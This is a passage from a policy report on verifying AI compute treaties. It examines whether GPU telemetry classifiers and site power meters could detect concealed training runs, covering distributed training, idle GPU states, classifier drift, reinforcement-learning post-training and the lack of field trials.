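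The experiments Seferis and Fist cited on training across distant sites used models of up to a billion parameters and four servers with eight H100s each, and needed about 500 times less communication than ordinary training. The later Covenant-72B run used a much larger model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats one of these low-communication methods as a threat to any scheme that relies on slow networks to prevent training, and mentions others that may need even less communication.

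Splitting a run across sites doesn't remove all of its signals. The GPUs within each site usually still synchronise at every step, so each site would still show the rhythm, though on a smaller scale. If the 1,000 hidden GPUs were spread evenly over ten sites of 10,000 GPUs each, they would make up 1% of each site. Nobody has tested whether a site meter could detect a share that small.

Evidence that several sites are working together wouldn't prove wrongdoing. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) discusses distributed training as a way for Europe to build frontier models and recommends simpler cross-border rules. Under a permit system, a verifier would need to know which joint runs the operators had declared.

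### A cluster that keeps changing

The experiments on single GPUs used short lists of workloads, but a working cluster may run many models with constantly changing demand. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, show how this complicates even the definition of idle. They took readings every second for 31 days from 756 NVIDIA GPUs of six types at an academic cluster. GPUs often had a program loaded but did almost nothing, and in this state they drew far more power than with no program loaded. One L40S, a data-centre GPU, drew about 110 watts in this state and 35 watts after the program ended.

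This state accounted for 48% of the energy used by jobs that served models to users. It also took up 13% of the running time of training jobs, often after the GPU had exchanged data with its host computer. A signature check would need recordings of both kinds of idleness. A classifier would also have to recognise training jobs that stop and start, since five seconds recorded during a pause may contain no sign of training.

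Large jobs don't always keep their chips busy. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) studied 75,703 jobs from one month on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer with 7,168 GPUs. Average GPU utilisation was highest, at about 47% to 48%, for jobs on 33 to 512 GPUs. Among jobs on more than 512, the median was only about 20%. Perlmutter runs general scientific work, so these results don't contradict the expectation that frontier training is steady, but they suggest that a verifier shouldn't base its thresholds on assumptions about how well people run large jobs.

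Classifiers also go out of date, as the one for the Summit supercomputer did within three months. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that classifiers would have to cope with changes in hardware, software and training algorithms. Large operators usually install new software on a few machines at a time, so a verifier might have to accept signals from both the old and new software for days. This would make it easier for an operator to hide unapproved work.

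New chips cause a similar problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked on NVIDIA GPU models missing from its training data, but it relies on readings from NVIDIA's own software interface. For chips made by AMD, Google or Huawei, a verifier would need equivalent readings and probably new recordings. Even in Lei and colleagues' all-NVIDIA cluster, some GPU types lacked counters for particular kinds of computation or for traffic over NVLink. Monitoring with a site power meter depends much less on who made the chips, because the rhythm it detects comes from synchronisation.

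### Post-training that looks like inference

Post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model after its main training run, often includes reinforcement learning. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to generate the answers it learns from.

Suppose each round of generating and learning takes five minutes and ends with one update. If a five-second window counts as training only when it contains a complete optimiser step, at most one of the round's 60 windows would count. That is less than 2%, below the telemetry classifier's false-positive rate of about 3%. A classifier might also flag the backward passes before the update, but it would correctly label most of the round as inference.

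If the developer updated the model on a separate 1,000 GPUs, the 9,000 GPUs generating answers would look like ordinary servers, except that they would receive new weights every few minutes. A log of weight hashes would be more useful than another measurement of power draw. The site meter might miss the run because a five-minute cycle is far too slow for the frequencies it searches. It could still detect the updates if each contained enough shorter, regularly timed steps.

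This is partly a problem with the rule. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If a developer generates four answers for every one it trains on, generation accounts for 57% of the operations. A run of 2 × 10^24 operations would then include about 0.86 × 10^24 for training on the answers, so it would exceed the treaty's threshold only if the rule also counted generation. Which total the rule should use can't be settled with a detector. If the rule should count generation, the verifier also has to find out what each batch of answers was for, which may require the operator's records or replay.

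### No field trial yet

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a field trial that tested any of these methods on a production cluster with known hidden training and counted the false alarms. The studies by Lei and colleagues and by Cankur and colleagues come closest in scale, but they measured how people use GPUs. Both relied on scheduler records to match readings to jobs, and Lei and colleagues sorted jobs into broad types using keywords in those records. This approach is good enough for studying energy use, but not for measuring how often a classifier is wrong.

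These studies show that collecting the data is practical. Lei and colleagues' program used less than 0.05% of a server's CPU time and produced 20 to 100 megabytes of compressed logs per server a day. On Perlmutter, administrators collected readings every ten seconds, and users couldn't change the rate. But neither dataset can be used to test the site-meter method, because the readings were taken at most once a second, which is too slow to capture the method's rhythm.

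A cloud provider could run a first trial without a hostile operator. It could run a detector on jobs it already understood, over several weeks that included a few software updates, and count the false alarms. Recording when the alarms occurred and on which GPUs would give the first real estimate of how strongly errors are correlated. The provider could then start training jobs of different sizes without telling the people who ran the detector, beginning with a job on 1,000 GPUs beside ordinary inference.
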